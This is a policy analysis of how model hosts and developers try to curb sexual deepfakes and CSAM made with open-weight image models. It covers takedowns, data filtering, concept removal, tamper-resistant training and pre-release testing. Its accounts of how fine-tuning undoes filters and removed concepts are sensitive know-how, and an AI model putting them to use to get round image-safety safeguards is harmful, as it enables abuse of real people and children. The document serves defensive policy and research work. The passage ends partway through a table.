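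Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models, and other users used it to copy them. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, hundreds of people joined a chat group to organise the work, and some shared software that uploaded models in batches. They put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, roughly a tenth of those Civitai deleted. The copies had generic names, so nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity, but a separate website listed which person each one depicted. Civitai could have made this harder by hiding the models on the day it announced the ban and letting only the original uploaders retrieve them.

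Hugging Face was slow to act, although a group of its executives had called for an end to nonconsensual deepfake pornography the year before, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Kamachee and colleagues cite evidence that some models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. Some of the models depicted celebrities who were under 18 in the source pictures.

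Part of the trouble was that Hugging Face's rules could be read in different ways. They ban sexual content created without consent, but a file of weights is not itself sexual content, and its purpose may be clear only from its name or example pictures. Hawkins and colleagues quote a broader rule against content published without the consent of the people it represents, which would cover almost all these models. A few months later, 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly banned such models.

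Many of the deleted models survived. Nearly all the sexual models that 4chan users linked to in early 2026 were on a single archive site. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the models there had disappeared from their original host at least once but remained available. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms often associated with sexual deepfakes and CSAM, and got more than 29,000 results. Some of the terms were ordinary words, so many of those models may be harmless. This total can't be compared with the 34,439 celebrity models of 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated that count since the ban.

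The evidence on Civitai's ban therefore shows only enforcement activity. People on the 4chan board were still making celebrity deepfakes with SDXL nine months later, so the ban did not stop committed users. It may have stopped some casual users who would download a model from a popular site but not search for an archive, though nobody has measured how many. Ding and colleagues want researchers to study how a measure against one part of this system affects the others, and the move to Hugging Face illustrates the need.

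### What Australia obtained from Hugging Face

Australia's regulator, eSafety, got Hugging Face to change its terms of service. eSafety had warned the company that Australians were downloading models from the site to make CSAM, including images of real children. It also said that the site hosted nudify models of the kind used against Australian students. The new terms, in place by November 2025, require everyone with an account to take steps to keep the models they upload from being misused to make CSAM or material that promotes terrorism.

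The new terms also require Hugging Face to act when it learns, from a user's report or its own checks, that someone has broken them. If it doesn't, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The terms apply to every account holder, so an Australian rule now binds uploaders in other countries.

The terms don't cover sexual deepfakes of adults, and Hugging Face has to enforce them only once it knows about a breach, which gives it little reason to look for one. The announcement also doesn't include the number of models removed, so there is no measure of what the change achieved.

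Australian rules also treat hosts as a separate category. eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), which covers pornography and other restricted material, sets fixed measures for "model distribution platforms" and does not require them to do a risk assessment. This makes compliance easier to check, but hosts don't have to work out which of their models cause the most harm.

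### Apps that run on the host's own servers

Hugging Face stores model files and also lets people publish small apps, called Spaces, that run a model in the browser, so a visitor can edit a photograph without downloading anything. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, audited these apps in June 2026. They used an AI model to read the code of popular apps that produce images or video, and found that only 3% checked the output and none checked the request or the uploaded picture. They then tested the models behind nine leading image-editing apps with a simple request to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven complied.

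To see what visitors wanted, Bouchaud and Semenzin published their own image-editing apps, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They did not advertise the apps as sexual. Of 1,081 different requests received in a week, 73% were sexual. Among those, 83% (about 650) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% (about 50) involved a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved someone recognisable.

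The claim that 73% is a lower bound is doubtful, because a person who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and each new wording would count separately. Some of the pictures may also show people who don't exist. But even if half the sexual requests were repeats, the rest would still outnumber the ordinary requests.

Officials responded to the findings within days. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that France's commissioner for children referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the media regulator and a police reporting service. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company how many apps could make such images and how many it had removed. The letter cites press reports that Hugging Face had admitted a "gap" in the safeguards some developers used,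 and had said it was technically unable to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform.

Hugging Face could test the apps it hosts, even if it's right that it can't easily filter every request because each app has its own code. The August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically checks whether an app can produce a sexual deepfake. The prototype identified such apps on Hugging Face. The company could run a similar test before listing an image-editing app, and again whenever the app's author changes it. Since the apps run on its own servers, it can also switch off any that fail, as xAI could with Grok.

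### What a host can do, and how to measure it

The table lists the main controls a host can use. For each one, it gives a figure the host could publish and the main way the control fails.

| Control | What to measure | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Upload rules, such as proof of consent for models of real people | Share of a random sample of new uploads that break the rules | Uploaders hide what a model is for |
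| Search and tag controls | Rule-breaking models found by a fixed set of searches, and their downloads | Other websites link straight to the file |
| Matching of re-uploaded files | Share of known deleted files that are back on the site | Altered files no longer match |
| Bans for repeat offenders | Share of removed models that came from previously punished users | People open new accounts |
| Fast responses to reports | Time from report to removal, and downloads in between | Earlier downloads remain in use |
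| Tests of apps | Share of apps that undress a test picture | Users can run the same model at home |

Hugging Face could have caught many of the models copied from Civitai by matching files. Civitai identifies each model by a file hash, a string of characters computed from the file's contents. 404 Media traced copies of deleted models to Hugging Face using a list of hashes from two researchers at the University of Zurich. Hugging Face could have checked uploads against the same list, whatever the files were called. File hashes are more fragile than the image fingerprints that social networks use, because any change to a file produces a completely different hash, but matching would still have stopped people from copying unaltered files in bulk. For this to work routinely, hosts would have to share their lists, as platforms already do with fingerprints of intimate images.

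Banning uploaders also looks promising, because relatively few people upload most of the models. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded the 34,439 celebrity models on Civitai, and one of them had uploaded 975. If Civitai had banned each user after their first such model, and none had returned under another name, it would have had 92% fewer of these models. The real reduction would be smaller, since opening a new account is easy. A host could make returning harder by requiring new users to verify a phone number or wait before uploading image models.

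Upload rules work only if the host checks the files. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for CSAM. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site meant to produce photorealistic images of minors, but they relied on names and descriptions, which an uploader can disguise. Testing a suspicious model by generating images could create illegal material. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes inspecting a model's weights and internal calculations instead, to work out what kind of pictures someone used to fine-tune it. The method still needs controlled experiments, so hosts can't rely on it yet.

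A rule that requires consent would also block some models of real people made for satire. Two of the models that Civitai deleted depicted Vladimir Putin. A host could exempt politicians, but a model made for satire can also produce sexual images. Losing some satirical models from a public website seems acceptable, because people can still make political images with other tools.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that deleting models can help even though copies exist elsewhere. They cite research on online piracy, in which removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although determined users could still find the copies. This evidence also bears on the argument that closing nudify services is futile. People who make sexual deepfakes may behave differently, but many are teenagers with little technical skill, so making models harder to find may still deter them.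 Fast removal also matters because hosts can't delete copies that users have already downloaded, and the celebrity models on Civitai averaged about 430 downloads each.

Hosts also need to apply their rules consistently. In a parallel case, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones stayed up. A count of removals would make that look like progress. Regular checks of a random sample of the hosted models, preferably by outsiders, would show whether abusive models were becoming rarer on the site.

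Even a host that did all this would still distribute Stable Diffusion and Wan, because most people use them for other things. A person who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate may need only one of these general-purpose models and a photograph. Only the model's developer can make that harder, and it has to do so before releasing the weights.

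## Filtering the training data before an open-weight release

Developers can make an image model worse at producing sexual pictures by removing such pictures from its training data. Users cannot switch this safeguard off, as they can a filter that runs alongside the model, but they can fine-tune the model to produce sexual pictures. The evidence suggests that people use filtered models much less for sexual content, but that filtering does little to stop someone who knows how to alter the weights.

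### What a developer can remove

Every developer should remove CSAM from the training data, but that alone does not keep a model from producing it. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) explains that image models can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on family photographs and adult pornography may be able to merge the two. The developer therefore also has to remove images of children, sexual content or both.

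| What the developer removes | What this is meant to prevent | What the model gets worse at |
|---|---|---|
| Children | CSAM | Family scenes, schools, playgrounds |
| Nudity and sexual content | CSAM and sexual deepfakes of adults | Lawful adult images, some art |
| Both | The same, with a second barrier against CSAM | All of the above |
| All people | Any picture of a person | Most of what users want |

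For a developer who can filter out only one category well, sexual content is a better choice than images of children. Removing sexual content should help protect both children and adults, whereas removing images of children does nothing for a woman whose colleague wants a fake nude of her. But sexual content is harder to define, because the filter has to deal with swimwear, statues and medical pictures, while a filter for children needs only an age limit. Creţu and colleagues chose to study child filtering partly for this reason.

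Filtering can only remove examples of naked bodies and sexual acts from the training data. It can't prevent the use of a victim's photograph, which was probably never in that data and is supplied by the person making the deepfake, such as a colleague.

Stability AI faced this choice when it released version 2 of Stable Diffusion in November 2022. Meyer (2022) reports in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that founder Emad Mostaque told users the company had to prevent either images of children or pornography, because allowing both would lead to disaster. The company removed the pornography. Some users accused it of censorship, and one critic quoted by The Decoder objected that "an artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything".

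Mostaque replied that users could fine-tune the model on sexual images themselves. He thereby answered the complaint about artistic freedom, but also conceded that anyone with worse intentions could do the same.

### How detection works and what it costs

Training datasets can contain billions of images, so developers rely on software to filter them. A classifier scores each image for how likely it is to be sexual, and the developer discards everything above a threshold. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives a threshold of 0.1. A lower threshold catches more sexual images but also discards more harmless ones.

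How much a developer loses by filtering depends on the dataset. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) filtered a selection of LAION-5B images at a threshold of 0.2 and kept over 90% of them. But Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the version 2 filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder to generate good pictures of people. Within weeks, the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter.

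Finding images of children in the training data is also difficult. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 methods, including software that estimates age from faces, models that answer questions about a picture, and keyword searches of captions. The most sensitive method combined pictures and captions. In a sample of about 10,000 images of people, it found 93.9% of those showing children, but it also flagged 35% of those without any. Nearly two-thirds of the images it flagged showed no child.

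Even a small miss rate leaves many images in a large dataset. The researchers used the same method on LAION-Face, a set of 34 million pictures with human faces. It found about 87% of the children and removed more than a quarter of the dataset, but still left an estimated 519,000 pictures of children.

The sorting took eight powerful graphics processors nine days. At that rate, two billion images would take the same processors almost a year and a half, but a company with 500 of them could finish in under nine days. The computing required is a serious obstacle for a university laboratory, but it is not a good reason for a large developer to skip filtering.

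Filtering out images of children also affected other subjects. When Creţu and colleagues prompted the filtered LAION-Face model for a playground, it produced a recognisable one less often than the unfiltered model. The mothers it drew looked older, and its pictures of women looked more like paintings. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems on one dataset but caused new ones on another. A standard measure of overall image quality mostly showed no significant change, so developers need to check related subjects individually.

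### What users did with three versions of Stable Diffusion

Kamachee and colleagues came closest to a field test of filtering when they compared the fine-tuned models that Civitai's users built from three generations of Stable Diffusion. The approximate numbers of other models below are calculated from the ratios.

| Version | Released | Sexual images in training data | Models tagged as sexual | Other models | Ratio of sexual to other |
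|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August to October 2022 | Yes | 37,075 | About 76,000 | 0.49 |
| 2 | November and December 2022 | Filtered | 186 | About 900 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Not disclosed | 19,015 | About 28,000 | 0.69 |

The number of sexual models fell about 200-fold from version 1 to version 2, but other models also fell about 80-fold because version 2 was unpopular in general. The ratio of sexual models to other models therefore fell only about 2.5-fold, and sexual models went from a third of the total to a sixth.

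Which figure better measures the filter's effect depends on why people avoided version 2. Some users said they had abandoned it because it could not produce sexual content, and the filter had also made it worse at drawing people. But Stability AI had changed other things too, including the text encoder, which converts a user's words into numbers the model can use. Meyer reports that version 2 was also worse at depicting celebrities and imitating particular artists. The filter reduced the number of sexual models about 200-fold if it caused all of version 2's unpopularity, and about 2.5-fold if it caused none. The true effect is probably somewhere in between.

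Sexual use returned with the next version, SDXL, which seems to complete the pattern. Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI had gone back to training on sexual images, but the company did not disclose this, and they infer it mainly from the rise in sexual use. They therefore cannot also use that rise as independent evidence of what happens without a filter.

In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) suspect the opposite, that Stability AI also filtered SDXL's data. They gave the three generations 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images, most of them sexual, and generated ten pictures for each. A safety checker flagged 20.9% of the pictures from version 1.5, 14.4% from version 2.1 and 11.3% from SDXL. If their guess is right, users readily adapted a filtered model, SDXL, for sexual content. Because the guess is unconfirmed, the comparison on Civitai contains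 only one model that we know had a serious filter.

Version 1 also stayed available, so people who wanted sexual images could keep using it. The sharp drop in sexual models based on version 2 therefore does not show that people made fewer sexual images overall, let alone fewer deepfakes. Nobody has measured whether filtering reduced the number of people targeted.

A developer's statement that it filtered the training data is not enough to show that the filter worked. Alibaba reported in a single sentence that it had scored and filtered all the training data for its video model Wan, but people use Wan heavily to make sexual videos. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and got no reply. Outsiders could judge such a filter if the developer published the filter's threshold, how much data it removed, and how many sexual images remained in a manually checked random sample.

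### How many tries a determined user needs

Creţu and colleagues instead measured how hard it is for one person to get a forbidden picture from a filtered model. If each independent try succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Their measure of difficulty is the smallest n that brings this chance to a chosen level, such as 95%.

If a quarter of tries succeed (r = 0.25), a user needs 11 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success, because ten give only a 94.4% chance. If one in a thousand succeeds (r = 0.001), the user needs 2,995. The formula probably overstates the number for a real user, who can learn from failed attempts.

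Even if someone needed 2,995 tries, that would not protect an open-weight model well. At five seconds per picture, they could make them all in just over four hours on a private computer, unobserved. The same success rate protects a hosted model much better, because its owner could notice thousands of similar requests and close the account.

The researchers could not lawfully test CSAM, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Like CSAM, it combines a child with something that changes how the child looks. They trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets, and human raters judged the results. The table shows the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of success.

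| Test of the filtered model | CC3M (2.3 million images) | LAION-Face (34 million images) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests written by hand | 12 | 9 |
| Requests improved by software | 9 | 7 |
| After fine-tuning on pictures of children | One more than the unfiltered model | Same as the unfiltered model |

About a quarter of the pictures from the filtered models succeeded without any change to the weights. Fine-tuning for 16 minutes on one graphics card removed nearly all the remaining difficulty. Creţu and colleagues argue that altering an open-weight model should take about as much effort as training a new one from scratch.

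The filter also made the children in the pictures look older, which the number of tries doesn't measure. Raters put their average age at about 15 for the filtered models, compared with seven or eight for the unfiltered ones. After fine-tuning, the filtered models' average fell to 10 or 11. The filter made it harder to depict young children, but that would be little help to a teenager targeted by a classmate.

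In the test closest to a deepfake, the researchers taught the models to reproduce three child actors from a few photographs of each. They found no significant difference between the filtered and unfiltered models, but the test was small, with only five raters, and could have missed a modest effect.

Fine-tuning might have undone even a perfect filter. To imitate one, Creţu and colleagues chose a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had been trained, so the training data could not have included it. No written description got the model to draw the character. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses. One character is probably easier to learn than a broad category such as nudity, so this does not prove that users could undo every filter as quickly.

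The study has other limits. Glasses are a much simpler addition than sexual content, and the datasets were small by commercial standards. With a larger dataset, the forbidden picture would probably be easier to generate, because the same filter would miss more pictures of children. The researchers filtered out children, not nudity, so their figures do not directly measure protection against sexual deepfakes of adults.

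### What remains after every unsafe image is gone

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing nudity filters. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which develops the open-weight model Flux. The team trained the same kind of image model several times, varying the share of unsafe images in the data. "Unsafe" covered nine categories, including nudity, sexual content, violence, weapons and hate. The table shows the results for datasets of about eight million images.

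| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

These rates are high because nine in ten test requests were for unsafe pictures. When the requests were harmless, about 1% of the output was unsafe, whatever the training data contained. An ordinary user would therefore not notice whether the developer had filtered the data.

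The proportion of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of the model's output was unsafe when the dataset held eight million images, and 26.2% when it held one million. Developers often shrink a dataset to its most attractive pictures. If sexual images survive that selection more often than others, their proportion rises, so developers should check the proportion again afterwards.

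When Friedrich and colleagues discarded every training image that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the model's output was still unsafe. The classifiers may have missed some unsafe images, but Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model can build unsafe scenes from individually safe parts. This ability to combine things also worries Creţu and colleagues.

Filtering seems to work better for nudity than for most other categories. Removing all the unsafe images from the original dataset reduced unsafe output by 4.1 percentage points. Nudity made up 28% of those images but accounted for 1.8 points of the reduction, while weapons made up a larger share and accounted for only 0.8 points. A model probably needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, whereas it can make a hateful picture out of ordinary people and objects.

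Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of image quality after filtering, whereas Stability AI did with version 2. This is probably because they removed only 1.2% of their images, while Stability AI's strict threshold also discarded many harmless pictures of people. A developer can probably avoid most of the quality loss by using a more accurate classifier.

Later training removed some of the benefit. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe, a common way to improve a model's output. Unsafe output from the fully filtered model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It remained safer than the model with the most unsafe training data, but the gap narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. They did not test fine-tuning on sexual images, which is what someone who wanted to undo the filter would do.

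### Why the results seem to conflict

Kamachee and colleagues see filtering as a substantial barrier, while Creţu and colleagues conclude that it gives open-weight models no protection. Both can be right, because the Civitai figures reflect the behavior of a whole population of users, while the experiments show what a determined user can do. Sixteen minutes of fine-tuning is easy for someone who knows how, but a schoolboy who wants a deepfake of a classmate may not know where to start. Creţu and colleagues were considering people who seek out CSAM, whom they expect to be highly motivated, but many people who make sexual deepfakes are less persistent.

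One person with the right skills can fine-tune a filtered model to restore the missing content, then upload the result for everyone else to download. Few people did this with version 2 of Stable Diffusion, perhaps because version 1 already gave them what they wanted. If every good new model were filtered, people would have more reason to do it. Filtering will therefore protect against casual users only if model hosts also remove versions that people have altered for abuse.

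Filtering has worked much better in text models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological weapons from a language model's training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material, while earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. This is weak evidence for filtering image models' training data, although Kamachee and colleagues cite it in support. Knowledge about biological weapons consists of many separate facts, whereas an image model that can already draw skin and bodies probably needs far fewer examples to learn nudity.

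### Whether older models make filtering pointless

A developer might object that filtering a new model achieves nothing because unsafe models are already public and nobody can recall them. Old models do remain useful for abuse. The Stable Diffusion family was still the most common source of synthetic images on the message board that Cui and colleagues studied in 2026.

But new models can add to the problem. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, even though Stable Diffusion had been public for two years. Of the Flux variants they examined, 29% depicted real people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants. Some uploaders might otherwise have used Stable Diffusion, but the fact that so many switched suggests that the older models weren't good enough for everyone.

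Kamachee and colleagues answer the objection with harm reduction, the principle that a measure can be worthwhile even if some people get around it. The piracy research they cite in defence of deleting models from hosting sites also supports the principle here, but only indirectly. Older models cancel the benefit of filtering a new one only if they are as good and as easy to use.

Early choices about training data have lasting effects. Researchers reported CSAM in the LAION-5B dataset in December 2023, and its compilers released a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the original. Their continued use supports the claim that old models persist, but it is also a reason not to release another unsafe model that people will use for years.

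If every developer relied on the objection, each new generation of models would be unsafe, and the next developer could use the same excuse. But a developer who filters when others don't may lose users, as Version 2 did to an older model from the same company. Version 2's successor had a looser filter. A legal duty on all developers to filter would reduce that disadvantage, at least among companies the law can reach.

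The objection is strongest when a new image model is only slightly better than those already public, and much weaker when the model can do something new. Before capable open-weight video models such as Wan appeared, few people could turn one photograph of a classmate into a convincing sexual video, and no older model would have been an adequate substitute. Developers therefore have the most to gain from strict filtering when a release adds a new capability.

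## Safeguards added after training and the tests to run before release

A developer who has filtered the training data can also ship a separate filter with the finished model or change its weights so that it no longer generates sexual images. Anyone who runs the model privately can switch the filter off. Changes to the weights last longer, but ordinary fine-tuning often undoes part of them. Developers could measure how well these changes hold up before releasing a model, but few have reported doing so.

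### A filter shipped with the weights

*HOSE* (2026) describes two common kinds of filter, neither of which changes what the model can draw. One rejects user requests that look sexual. The other checks the finished picture and replaces it with a black image if it finds nudity.

A request filter typically converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then blocks the request if the numbers are too close to those of a known unsafe one. A stricter limit catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless requests. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a false-alarm rate of up to 99% for existing filters. That must be an extreme case, because nobody would use an image generator that refused nearly everything. The paper also points out that each refusal helps a persistent user learn where the limit is. Its system returns a picture with the sexual part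 edited out, so the user gets no clear refusal to learn from.

Users who run the model on their own computer can delete the filter. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that the first Stable Diffusion's filter, licence and pre-release beta test were not substantial barriers to misuse.

Developers should still ship a filter, because many people use open-weight models through other people's apps. A well-meaning app operator may leave the filter on if it comes with the model, but may never add one otherwise. In the Hugging Face audit, very few apps checked their output. A filter also protects people who get a sexual picture without asking for one.

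### How concept removal works

Concept removal changes the model's weights. In a common version, the developer compares the model's predictions for a prompt that mentions nudity with its predictions for an empty prompt. The difference shows how mentioning nudity changes the picture. The developer then trains the model to shift its predictions in the opposite direction when a prompt mentions nudity, while keeping its other pictures close to the originals.

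This works well on a model that nobody alters afterwards. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) used 4,703 prompts designed to produce inappropriate pictures. Software found 646 exposed body parts in the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 15 after the paper's removal method and 18 to 23 after other recent methods. *SafeDiffusion-R1* warns that suppression this strict may also affect related harmless subjects.

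The test may have been too easy, since a person who wants a sexual picture will usually ask for one directly. *Haste Makes Waste?* found the same set of requests not explicit enough and used a different set to test for nudity.

*Haste Makes Waste?* also shows why developers need to test every version they release. Many image models come in a fast version, trained to imitate a slower model in one to four steps instead of 28 or 50. The fast versions were often less safe than the slower models, and existing methods for removing a concept worked less well on them. This was true even when the researchers removed the concept from the slow model before making the fast one. On FLUX Schnell, a fast model from the German company Black Forest Labs, earlier removal methods left at least 16.1% of test pictures unsafe, while a new method designed for fast models left 4.6% unsafe.

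### What ordinary fine-tuning undoes

Concepts removed from a model can return even when nobody is trying to restore them. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) showed that fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated images could bring them back. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) describes the same risk for companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model, even though the customers never receive the weights.

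In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), He, Liu and colleagues removed unsafe concepts from two open-weight models, then fine-tuned them for an unrelated purpose. Most of the fine-tuning used pictures in the style of a Japanese cartoon. People then judged the results of 50 requests, counting violence and blood as well as nudity.

| Model | Unsafe pictures originally | After removal | After removal and fine-tuning |
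|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 5, 8 or 11 of 50, depending on the fine-tuning method |
| FLUX | 11 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 7 of 50 |

With only 50 pictures per test, the rise from 3 to 7 on FLUX could easily be due to chance. The rise from 2 to 11 on Stable Diffusion is much harder to explain that way.

The filter shipped with Stable Diffusion also blocked fewer pictures after fine-tuning. It blocked seven of the 50 from the edited model, four after one fine-tuning method and none after the other two. Some of the seven may have been harmless, but the filter may also be worse at recognising nudity in a cartoon style. If so, an app built on a fine-tuned model could be less safe even with the filter on.

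In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (2025), Li, Gu and colleagues ran a larger test, comparing removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after 200 steps of fine-tuning on harmless pictures. Each step slightly adjusts the model's weights using one or more pictures. For sexual requests, the table shows the share of pictures that software flagged as inappropriate. ResAlign is Li and colleagues' own method.

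| Removal method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on one harmless set | After fine-tuning on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

AdvUnlearn looked much safer than ESD before fine-tuning but ended up worse on the second set. A developer who tested only before fine-tuning would have chosen AdvUnlearn.

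People who make add-on weights for landscapes or cartoon characters could unintentionally restore a model's ability to draw nudity and then share the result. An abuser looking for a sexual image model would then not need to do any fine-tuning.

### Training a model to resist changes

Tamper-resistant training tries to keep the concept out after someone alters the model. The term "immunized" model means much the same: one whose weights are difficult to fine-tune for chosen harmful uses. Li and colleagues do this by adding a third term to the usual objective for concept removal. The developer looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

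**H(now) + α × Q + β × [H(after fine-tuning) − H(now)]**

H measures how well the model can produce harmful pictures, and Q measures how far its ordinary predictions have drifted from those of the original model. The third term penalises a model whose harmful ability comes back after fine-tuning. The developer chooses α and β to set how much each term counts. If β is zero, the third term disappears and the formula describes ordinary concept removal.

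Li and colleagues set β to 0.8, so harm after fine-tuning counted four times as much as harm now. In an invented example, two models make equally good ordinary pictures, but model A scores 0.1 for harm now and 0.9 after fine-tuning, while model B scores 0.3 and 0.4. A developer using ordinary removal would choose A. With β at 0.8, the harm terms total 0.74 for A and 0.38 for B, so the developer would choose B.

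To estimate the third term, the developer repeatedly copies the model, fine-tunes the copy briefly and measures how much of the harmful ability returns. The developer then adjusts the original model to reduce that amount. These trial runs should vary. When Li and colleagues used the same pictures and settings every time, 18.3% of the model's output was inappropriate after later fine-tuning. Varying the pictures cut this to 3.2%, and varying the settings as well cut it to 1.9%. A developer can't try every kind of fine-tuning that users will do, so the protection may be weaker against kinds that weren't tried.

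The procedure took about an hour on one powerful graphics processor and made the model's ordinary pictures only slightly worse. Current models are much larger than Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the procedure would require more computation, but this is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for a company that can afford to train such a model.

ResAlign also did better than the other methods when Li and colleagues mixed sexual images into the fine-tuning data, although its protection weakened as the share of sexual images grew. They think perfect resistance is "inherently difficult—if not impossible", because a person can always teach the model the missing ability as a new skill.

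*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) tried to make a model resist deliberate attempts to restore sexual content. Training alternates between two tasks. In one, the developer trains the model to draw harmless pictures. In the other, the developer shows it sexual pictures, trains it to draw them incorrectly, and replaces the signals they produce inside the model with random noise. Without the noise, the model might fail to draw sexual content but keep a usable internal representation of it, which fine-tuning could quickly reconnect to the output.

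The protected model still produced noisy or failed pictures after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content, the longest run Abdalla and colleagues tested. An ordinary removal method let the content return quickly. An older tamper-resistant method also blocked the content, but made the model bad at learning harmless subjects.

This result is promising but much less conclusive than the number of steps suggests. For sexual content, Abdalla and colleagues show sample pictures at 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps but do not report how often the model failed. They used only 40 sexual images, some to build the defence and the rest to attack it, and tested one old model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. An attacker with more images and time might succeed. In their test with painters' styles, the defence blocked the style completely for about 600 steps, then the model began to copy individual training pictures.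 They also protected the model against only one concept at a time and say the method does not guarantee full immunity.

Tamper resistance therefore seems most useful against accidental restoration and casual misuse. It could also discourage some people from making the altered versions that others download. But these results come from laboratory tests on old models. Nobody has measured whether any filter, removal method or tamper-resistant model reduced the number of people targeted, so the evidence on actual harm is graded "no measurement".

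### Tests before release

Developers usually test a model by giving it requests and checking the pictures. This is a reasonable test of a hosted model, because most users can only send requests. Developers learn much less from it about an open-weight model, which people can alter before they use it. Kamachee and colleagues therefore want developers to also test open-weight models under harmful fine-tuning.

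A developer could use the following procedure.

| Step | What to measure | What the result should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Test every version as shipped | Share of sexual requests that succeed, with and without the filter | Whether a version needs more work |
| Try to restore the ability | Time, money and skill needed to reach a chosen success rate | Whether the safeguards withstand alteration |
| Compare with public models | Quality and effort for the best models already available | How much the release would add |
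| Release in stages | Abuse attempts and failed safeguards during hosted use | Whether to publish the weights |
| Publish the results | All the figures above, without instructions | Whether outsiders can check the developer's judgement |
| Watch derivatives | Share of popular altered versions that can make sexual deepfakes | What to report to model hosts and fix in the next model |

The first test should include uploaded photographs, since a sexual deepfake often begins with one. Testers can use pictures of AI-generated adults so that no real person is targeted. They should also try each request several times, as a persistent user would. *Haste Makes Waste?* counts a request as successful if any of five pictures is unsafe.

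The second test needs trained people with legal permission, and British law may not yet protect them when they fine-tune a model for it. Nobody should make CSAM to test for it without specific authorisation. For most developers, a harmless stand-in like the one Creţu and colleagues used is better. Testers should report results for several levels of skill and time, because "the safeguard failed" could mean that a beginner undid it in ten minutes or that a specialist needed a month.

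That effort should be judged against what public models can already do. Suppose a specialist needs 20 hours to restore the ability, but an older public model produces equally convincing pictures after one hour of work. Releasing the new model would add little to the abuse. But if the new model can make a video that no public model can match, even 20 hours may be too little protection, because the specialist can share the altered version with everyone else.

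Developers can't know in advance what a large community will discover, and this is the best argument for a staged release. The developer first offers the model as a hosted service, perhaps with a way to fine-tune it there, and publishes the weights only after fixing the problems that appear. Stable Diffusion's beta test shows that a delay alone isn't enough. Kamachee and colleagues found no report that its testers had looked for sexual deepfakes.

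A trial period without abuse is weak evidence that a model is safe, because people who plan to abuse it may hold off while the developer is monitoring use. Running a hosted service is also expensive, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that staged release may be harder for academics and small developers than for large companies. A university group could reasonably skip the hosted stage for a weak model, but it should still run the first two tests if the model is strong.

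After release, the developer can repeat the tests on a sample of popular derivatives. The results would show whether the fine-tuning tests had predicted what users would do, which nobody knows yet. The developer can also ask model hosts to remove derivatives made for abuse.

### What developers have documented

Kamachee and colleagues also checked the public reports and licences of the ten families of video models whose use they had compared. They found no mention of concept removal, a staged release or tests under fine-tuning. The table shows what four of the best-known companies documented about sexual content.

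| Developer and model | Filtering of training data | Tests for sexual content | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Wan | One sentence | None mentioned | No mention of sexual deepfakes |
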